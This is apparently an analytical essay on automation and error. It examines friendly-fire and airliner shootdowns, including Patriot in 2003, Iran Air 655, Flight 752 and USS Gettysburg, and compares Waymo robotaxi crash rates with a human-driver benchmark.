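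Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the crew. The computer classified an object as such a missile if it met two conditions:

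1. Its flight path and other characteristics matched those of an anti-radiation missile.
2. It did not answer an electronic request to identify itself.

The programmers had based the first condition on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, so it was very broad. The Tornado met it when it began descending towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

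The second condition relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. The battery could send the encrypted signal, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power. The crew had set their switches correctly, and the cockpit may have shown no warning of the fault. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The computer could not distinguish a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter from an enemy missile, because neither would reply.

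The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. After the computer's initial error, the crew followed the rules for self-defence and fired the missile.

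In the second shootdown, on 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. By then, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit White's aircraft.

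The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from US Central Command. Operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for a missile, and each site's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account explains more, since Central Command did not say in its summary how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. In both accounts, the people involved had no independent check on the first error.

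The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so more than four-fifths of its missile warnings would have been wrong. With a thousand enemy missiles and a thousand friendly sorties, the same software would have given about one false warning for every thousand real ones.

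### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The plane followed a recognised airway. About seven minutes after take-off, the Vincennes fired two missiles, which hit the airliner eight nautical miles from the ship at 13,500 feet. All 290 people on board died, according to *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*.

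The Vincennes' combat system, Aegis, had correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing, but the crew believed it was a fighter descending towards them. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew misread the aircraft's height, speed and bearing, and that these mistakes led the captain, Will Rogers, to judge it a threat. In August 1988 the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, approved Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

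The mistaken beliefs also reached the public when Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, initially announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its usual corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

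*The Vicennes incident* treats a mix-up over track numbers as one possible cause of the confusion. The computers gave each object a track number, and the airliner's was at first 4474. The system later gave the airliner a different number and reused 4474 for an American aircraft far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* notes that this answer was true but described the wrong aircraft. 450 knots is about 520 miles an hour, the figure Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* attributes to Crowe's first announcement.

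If this explanation is right, the design of Aegis was partly to blame. Reusing a number within minutes makes people more likely to ask about the wrong aircraft. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, and operators had to compare successive readings on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Carlucci promised changes to the displays as well as psychological tests for operators.

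### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air-defence crews were expecting a counter-attack. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its forces had shot down the plane.

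In their final report, published in March 2021, Iranian civil aviation investigators said that soldiers had moved a mobile missile unit and failed to realign it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. He then fired without the permission his orders required, and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later when the target continued on its way.

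Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, rejected the report as incomplete. Its ministers said the report offered no hard evidence, and its Transportation Safety Board objected that the report described what had happened without adequately explaining why. A Canadian forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack. But the team held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open during a military alert and for failures of command and training, and criticised Iran for focusing on a few low-ranking people.

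Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the unit's alignment. If Iran's account is true, the operator's equipment gave him false information, which is an important difference from the case of the Vincennes crew. He could still have waited for an answer. Another country's investigators might have asked why his superiors let him work with a misaligned radar and a broken communication link, and why airliners were still taking off around him.

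### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Nobody died. The US Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025.

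Yemen's Houthi forces had been attacking ships with drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, but the people on watch did not know it was not working. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a surveillance aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

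Even so, the investigators concluded that the captain had enough information to avoid the mistake. He was responsible for the strike group's air defence, but his ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that night's operation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake partly to a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the ship did not challenge it firmly enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, the same fault that investigators found among the Patriot crews.

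| Case | What the equipment indicated | Who or what fired | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The crew, trusting the computer | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | A launcher in automatic mode, in Hawley's account | 1 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft | The crew, on the captain's decision | 290 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft approaching Tehran, in Iran's account | The operator, without permission | 176 |
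| Gettysburg, 2024 | Incomplete and unreliable identification | The crew, on the captain's decision | 0 |

The two Patriot shootdowns killed three people, while the two airliner shootdowns killed 466. The difference depends mostly on how many people were in each aircraft, so it is not evidence that the Patriot is safer than a human crew. A Patriot that mistook an airliner for a missile could have killed as many people.

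### Fear as a cause of error

Fear for their own lives may make an air-defence crew fire sooner, because a crew under attack can protect itself by firing. The argument that people are safer because they have something to lose assumes instead that fear makes them hold back. Petrov's situation at the Soviet warning centre was different, because reporting an attack would not have saved him.

The effect is easy to see in a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile, A the harm if the crew lets a hostile one through, and B the harm if they destroy a harmless one. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

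p · A > (1 − p) · B, which means p > B / (A + B).

If A and B are equal, the crew should fire only when the aircraft is more likely than not to be hostile. If their own danger makes A seem nine times as large as B, they will fire at any aircraft with more than a one in ten chance of being hostile. Conscience and fear of punishment increase B, which makes the crew less willing to fire. A personal stake can therefore make someone slower or quicker to shoot, depending on which loss weighs more at that moment.

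Fear may also distort p by changing what people believe they see. Fogarty's inquiry attributed the misreadings on the Vincennes to the psychological stress of combat, according to Time. The crew had been in battle for the first time that morning. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Carlucci and Crowe also thought stress had probably contributed. They found no negligence and recommended no discipline.

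Captain David Carlson of a second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, saw the same aircraft climbing steadily. It sent out no signals typical of a fighter and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it, so he correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than his. The Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time, so its crew had less to fear. That may have helped Carlson judge correctly, but the two ships also had different equipment and crews, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of fear.

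The stress explanation also calls for caution because it is convenient for a navy that has to account for 290 deaths without punishing anyone. A calm officer who asked about track 4474 would also have heard that it was descending. The operator who shot down Flight 752 probably expected an American attack, but no published evidence separates the effect of his fear from that of poor training or a misaligned radar. Fear plausibly contributed to these errors, but no inquiry has measured how much.

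The Patriot's programmers had made it similarly ready to fire, but they did so calmly and long before the battle. They set broad criteria for recognising a missile that would home in on the battery, so that the computer would seldom miss a real one. In terms of the calculation, they chose a low threshold for p. An engineer can inspect and change such a threshold much more easily than a frightened person's judgement. Until someone changes it, however, it applies even when the enemy has hardly any such missiles.

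The Patriot's operators were also afraid. They believed a missile was coming directly at them, and US investigators concluded that they fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The danger they perceived gave them a strong reason to accept the computer's classification, so the Patriot cases cannot show what happens when nobody involved has anything to lose.

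### Repeating one mistake

Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, argues in his 2018 book *Army of None* that an autonomous weapon can keep repeating an error until somebody intervenes or the weapon runs out of ammunition. A person who has to approve each shot may notice after the first that something is wrong, whereas the weapon can detect the error only if its designers gave it a way to do so. Other weapons with the same software may also make the same error at the same time, which is called a common-mode failure.

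The danger from a weapon firing at wrong targets depends on its rate of fire and how long someone takes to intervene. At two shots a minute, a five-minute delay allows ten wrong shots, unless the weapon runs out of ammunition first. An automatic system that can engage several targets at once could do far more damage in the same time.

The Patriot shootdowns partly support Scharre. The broad missile criteria were in the software rather than one operator's judgement, so another friendly aircraft with a dead transmitter and a similar descent could also have met them. After the first shootdown, commanders put launchers on standby, but the second happened 11 days later. The US Air Force then barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They did not fire again during the invasion, and by luck no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley points out that the restriction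 effectively took the Patriots out of use, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission.

But Hawley gives different causes for the second shootdown, radar interference and a misunderstood order rather than the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. No Patriot in 2003 fired repeatedly at friendly aircraft, so Scharre's argument about repeated firing concerns what a more autonomous weapon could do.

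People under stress can also repeat an error, because a false belief can persist from one shot to the next, especially when everyone who might correct it shares it. The crew of the Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets within about a minute and targeted a third without firing. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The Vincennes and the operator in Iran also fired two missiles each, though at a single target.

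Human error can spread between teams too. The Patriot operators grew more confident because other operators agreed with them, and Carlson kept a correct judgement to himself because he trusted a more advanced ship. In both cases, people mistook agreement or better equipment for independent evidence.

The reply weakens Scharre's contrast between people and machines but does not remove it. A human crew can launch only as fast as it can identify targets and give orders, and anyone in the chain may object. On the Gettysburg that safeguard failed for the first two jets, and the published accounts contain no explanation of why nobody fired at the third. An automatic weapon has fewer points at which an objection can stop it. It is also faster, so armies want it when dozens of missiles arrive together and human operators cannot keep up.

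Having a person supervise the machine helps only if that person can judge what it is doing. The Defense Science Board recommended more control for Patriot operators, and the army added false tracks to its training. Hawley supported these changes but thought the training was still too short. He found that operators still made similar errors in later tests when events did not follow the script. An American general described the difficulty of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

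### Why the cases yield no error rates

The two Patriot shootdowns can produce very different error rates, depending on what counts as an opportunity for error.

| Opportunity for error | Number | Rate with two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | about 1 in 6 |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft | about 2.5 million | about 1 in 1.2 million |

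The first figure comes from Hawley, who counts nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft. The last assumes that each of the 60 Patriot units could have seen every sortie, which overstates the number of sightings but agrees with the Defense Science Board's estimate of "millions". The first rate measures how often a launch was a mistake and the other two measure how rarely a friendly aircraft was hit, so the Patriot's critics and its manufacturer could cite different rates without either saying anything false.

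Two events are also too few for a precise rate. If the errors were independent and equally likely on every sortie, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. That assumption is doubtful because commanders changed the procedures after the first shootdown.

There is no comparable total for human crews. Nobody has published how many aircraft the Vincennes, the Iranian unit or the Gettysburg identified correctly, or how many similar crews did so in similar danger. Inquiries follow shootdowns, so they leave out crews who nearly fired but stopped. The Patriot record also lacks a systematic count of close calls, though Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of some during the 1991 Gulf War.

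Even reliable totals would not allow a fair comparison, because the conditions differed. Patriots were defending mainly against ballistic missiles, the Vincennes was in a gun battle, and the Iranian operator was defending a capital next to a busy airport. In the same war in Iraq, an American pilot made the reverse error and fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy missile site. A fair test would give trained crews and the software the same recorded radar tracks, with the same share of hostile aircraft and the same time to decide. The crews would know they were not in danger, so the test could not reproduce the fear of combat.

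## Crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers

Researchers can compare the failures of driverless taxis and human drivers over a known amount of similar work, which they cannot do for air defence. In the United States, driverless taxi operators must report crashes to a federal regulator, the largest operator publishes its mileage, and police in the same cities record human drivers' crashes.

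A driverless taxi carries cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its software compares the readings with a detailed map, identifies nearby vehicles and people, predicts where they will go, and chooses a path and a speed. It repeats this many times a second. Much of the software is a learned system, so nobody wrote down its response to each street scene. When the software cannot interpret something, the car can send a remote employee a request for information.

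Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It measures its driving in rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver in the car, whether or not a passenger is on board. This excludes test drives with a specialist behind the wheel, who could prevent a crash and make the software look safer than it is.

### How to build a human benchmark

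Raw crash reports from human drivers and driverless taxi companies cover different events. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, explains the difference in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Taxi companies report far more to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Until the rules changed in 2025, they had to report a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot.

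Trivial contacts are common. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Comparing the rate of all reported collisions per mile with police records would make the taxis look much worse than they are.

Waymo's researchers build their human benchmark, the adjusted crash rate of human drivers, in four steps:

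1. Take police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where the taxis work, and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis use, leaving out freeways.
2. Count the vehicles in crashes, not the crashes.
3. For injury crashes, allow for the 32 per cent that NHTSA estimates never reach the police.
4. Weight each part of a city by the share of the taxis' miles driven there.

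The crash rate for human drivers depends heavily on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. If the benchmark were 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would appear to crash almost twice as often.

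The weighting in step 4 can be written as

benchmark = Σ w(j) · h(j), summed over every area j,

where w(j) is the share of the taxis' miles in area j and h(j) is the human crash rate there. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in a city's centre and twice in its suburbs. If they do a fifth of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre should face a benchmark of 4.8. A fleet with three crashes per million miles is worse than the first figure and much better than the second. This is the same point as with a program's failure rate, which also depends on where the program is used.

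### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo's latest figures as of late November 2026 cover 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with the benchmark, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (55 fewer), 82 per cent fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle (357 fewer), and 82 per cent fewer with any reported injury (841 fewer).

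| Outcome of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The driverless taxis had only three serious crashes, but the gap between them and human drivers is too wide for luck to explain. If the benchmark is right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from about 85 to 99 per cent. A fourth serious crash would have lowered the estimated reduction from 95 to 93 per cent. The estimate for injury crashes depends more on method. Without the correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would be expected to have had about 696 injury crashes, and the reduction would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent.

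The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's vehicles had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with a predicted 72, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, a smaller reduction of 48 per cent.

The reason is probably that a car can do little about the driver behind it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the federal reports on 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, 24 times while it was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24 other crashes, somebody hit the Waymo from a different direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear.

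A typical rear-end crash has one vehicle that strikes and one that is struck, so about half of the 169 vehicles in the benchmark would have been struck from behind. If nearly all of Waymo's 88 were too, its taxis are hit from behind about as often as other cars, and they have fewer rear-end crashes overall because they hardly ever run into anyone else. Understanding AI found that when a Waymo did contribute to a crash, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. Some of the drivers who hit a Waymo from behind might not have crashed if they had been following a less cautious car.

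### Two smaller studies and why their numbers differ

Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo staff published an earlier comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million rider-only miles. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Peer reviewers check methods and reasoning but do not normally collect the data again.

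The IIHS researchers started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then incidents where the automation was switched off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a person would have called if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met this standard.

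Waymo's vehicles were involved in 89 of these crashes, 64 of them with no driver on board. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than for people driving in the same places.

| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 82% |
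| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injury or worse | 85% |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Police-reportable crash | 68% |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Injury crash | 81% |

Most of the difference between 68 and 95 per cent comes from which type of crash is counted. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's 82. Police-reportable crashes also include many minor collisions, which are harder for a careful driver to prevent. A collision that barely marks an ordinary car can break an expensive sensor on a driverless taxi, which raises the cost of the damage above the reporting threshold.

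Small crash counts explain much of the remaining difference. Over 56.7 million miles, human drivers would have had roughly 12 serious crashes, so one more or one fewer Waymo crash changes the result by about eight percentage points. The rise from 85 to 95 per cent is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's software improved. The IIHS figure of 68 per cent is also uncertain. It is based on 64 crashes and could plausibly be anything from 59 to 75 per cent.

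The city figures agree less well. IIHS found a rate 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where it had few crashes to analyse, the rate was 4 per cent higher. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Minor collisions in dense traffic could explain part of the gap between the two San Francisco figures, as could weighting by neighbourhood, which IIHS does not describe using. The direction of the result is well established, but the size of the difference in any one city remains uncertain.

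### Fatal crashes

Deaths are the outcome people care about most and the one these data measure worst. If a fleet can expect m fatal crashes over a given distance, the chance that it has none is e^(−m). The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−m) = 0.05, so m = 3.0.

A fleet with no fatal crash in 271.3 million miles could still have a true rate as high as 3.0 / 271.3 million, or about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

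Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation in reverse in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take about 40 years.

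Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, and there had been at least one death by then. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three fatal collisions involving its driverless vehicles up to that August, and no one found the Waymo at fault in any of them.

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in standstill traffic. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
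- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A Waymo was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company's report to NHTSA, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces. A motorcyclist ran into the back of it and fell into the road. Another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, as *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports.
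- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, as reported by Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*.

The 271 million miles do not include the Dallas crash, which happened after June and outside the five areas. The other two crashes apparently did happen within those miles, and are probably among the three in Waymo's most serious category. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes another crash, in Phoenix on 16 November 2026, in which a speeding car hit a stationary Waymo and the speeding car's driver went to hospital in a critical condition.

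Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.7 per 100 million. The upper bound is now the value of m at which the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes is 5 per cent. That value is 6.3, which gives a rate of 2.3 per 100 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's standard, a fleet with two deaths needs about 580 million miles, compared with 275 million for a fleet with none.

NHTSA put the national rate at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, and its early estimates for 2025 were closer to 1.1. These are rates of people killed, while Waymo's is a rate of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. An average fatal crash involves about one and a half vehicles, so the comparable human rate is perhaps 1.7 vehicles per 100 million miles. The national figure also includes rural roads and freeways, which are unlike the streets where the taxis drive. Waymo's rate of 0.7 is below all of these figures,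 but its upper bound is above them.

Counting only the crashes that a taxi caused brings Waymo's total back to zero and its upper bound to 1.1. The human rate must then also count only drivers who caused a crash. The United States has roughly 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so if one driver caused each of them, the human rate would be about the same as Waymo's upper bound. Pedestrians and cyclists cause some of these crashes, so the true human rate is a little lower, and the data are not quite enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower still.

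Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It instead cites the serious-injury category, which includes deaths, and a simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo designed both the software and the test, and a simulator includes only the kinds of event that someone has modelled.

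Zipper (2026) disputed the confidence of robotaxi supporters in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published in January. The title is still accurate for deaths, but the Waymo and IIHS results on injuries are hard to reconcile with it, at least on city streets. Zipper also argued that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, which could be true no matter how well the taxis drive.

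### Objections to the comparison

Nearly all the evidence comes from Waymo, which writes the crash reports and counts the miles. IIHS had to rely on both. But the law requires the reports, NHTSA can act against a company that leaves crashes out, and other drivers, passengers and police usually know when a crash has happened. Waymo also publishes the data behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculations. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in Waymo's June 2026 announcement that the consistency of the results across cities supported its conclusions.

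The serious-injury count may be too low. Waymo requests police reports only for crashes that its first report to NHTSA describes as serious or fatal, and it marks a case as unknown if the police report does not arrive in time. The count could therefore miss an injury that seemed moderate at first but proved serious. Even with ten more cases, the total would be 13 against an expected 58, or 78 per cent fewer.

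None of the five cities has much snow, so neither the taxis nor the people in the benchmark had to drive in it. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the two would compare in Minneapolis in January. Time of day is harder to account for, because crashes are more frequent late at night and Waymo has no hourly figures for human mileage with which to adjust the benchmark. The published reduction in crashes is too small if the taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and too large if they do a smaller share.

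Waymo says that its remote staff supply information while the software continues to drive, and that an outside audit found this arrangement in line with good practice. Their help still matters when comparing machines with human drivers, because the crash rate reflects both the software and the staff, much as an airliner's safety record reflects both its computers and its pilots.

Critics also object that the average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Drunk drivers are involved in crashes that account for about 30 per cent of American road deaths. Suppose they also account for 30 per cent of the crashes in the benchmark but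 only 2 per cent of the miles. The rate for everyone else is then

(1 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.02) = 0.71 of the average.

Against that tougher benchmark, Waymo's reduction in serious crashes is 93 per cent rather than 95, and its reduction in airbag crashes is 74 per cent rather than 82. The gap in airbag crashes would disappear only if impaired drivers caused more than four-fifths of all such crashes while driving hardly any miles. A very good driver may still be safer than a Waymo, but these data cannot settle that because nobody has measured the crash rate of very good drivers.

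The age of the cars explains little of Waymo's lower rate of injury claims, although newer cars brake better and protect people better than the old ones still on the road. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars from the model years 2018 to 2021.

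An empty taxi also has no one inside who could be hurt, which lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no better. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that caused an injury.

Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers leaves out some harm. Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, to match police records, which leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being hit. Understanding AI describes one crash excluded for this reason. In October 2025 a Waymo stopped in a lane of US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, a car swerving round it hit a pickup truck, and the truck fell more than 15 feet to the road below. The comparison also leaves out freeways.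 CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, without a collision.

A six-year average is also weak evidence about the current software, because Waymo pools every version it has released. The fleet has had one serious crash per 90 million miles, or about one every 23 weeks at 4 million miles a week. If an update doubled the risk, there would be one every 11 weeks, and serious crashes alone would not reveal the change before the next update. If an update made the cars only as safe as the average human driver, there would be almost one a week, and the change would soon be obvious. Because thousands of cars share the software, a fault that doubled the risk could spread to all of them while the published average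 hardly changed. To catch such a fault, Waymo relies on tests before each release and on more frequent events, such as minor collisions.

### Tesla, Zoox and other operators

These results cannot be transferred to other companies. Operators have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, a General Motors company that has since left the business, and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, which Amazon owns. Without mileage figures, nobody can tell whether these counts are high or low for the distance driven.

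Tesla has disclosed even less, redacting almost all the important information in its crash reports. It reported two injury crashes involving its taxis in July 2025 and none from August until Understanding AI's review the following spring. Its service was much smaller than Waymo's. A fleet that had driven only a million miles would be expected to have about four injury crashes at the human benchmark and fewer than one at Waymo's rate, so two would be compatible with either. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all claim to be safer than human drivers, but only Waymo has published enough data for others to check.

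Crash rates for driver assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise don't measure how safely the software drives on its own. A person has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, so the rates reflect the person as much as the software. IIHS warns that this supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust the system too much. Bainbridge had described the same difficulty for process operators.

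The best-known death in the testing of self-driving cars happened in Tempe in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian while an employee sat behind the wheel to prevent crashes. The death does not count toward any driverless fleet's crash record, because the car had a human supervisor, but it shows how much safety can depend on which company's software is driving.

According to the Los Angeles Times, the number of accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more of them on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. The rate is more useful to a passenger choosing how to travel, but residents need the total to know how often these cars will crash in their neighbourhood.

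### The claim that human error causes 94 per cent of crashes

Supporters of driverless cars often say that 94 per cent of crashes are due to human error. The figure comes from a 2015 NHTSA report on 5,470 crashes investigated between 2005 and 2007. Investigators chose a "critical reason" for each crash, the last failure in the chain of events leading up to it. They assigned this reason to a driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to a vehicle in about 2 per cent, and to the surroundings in about 2 per cent.

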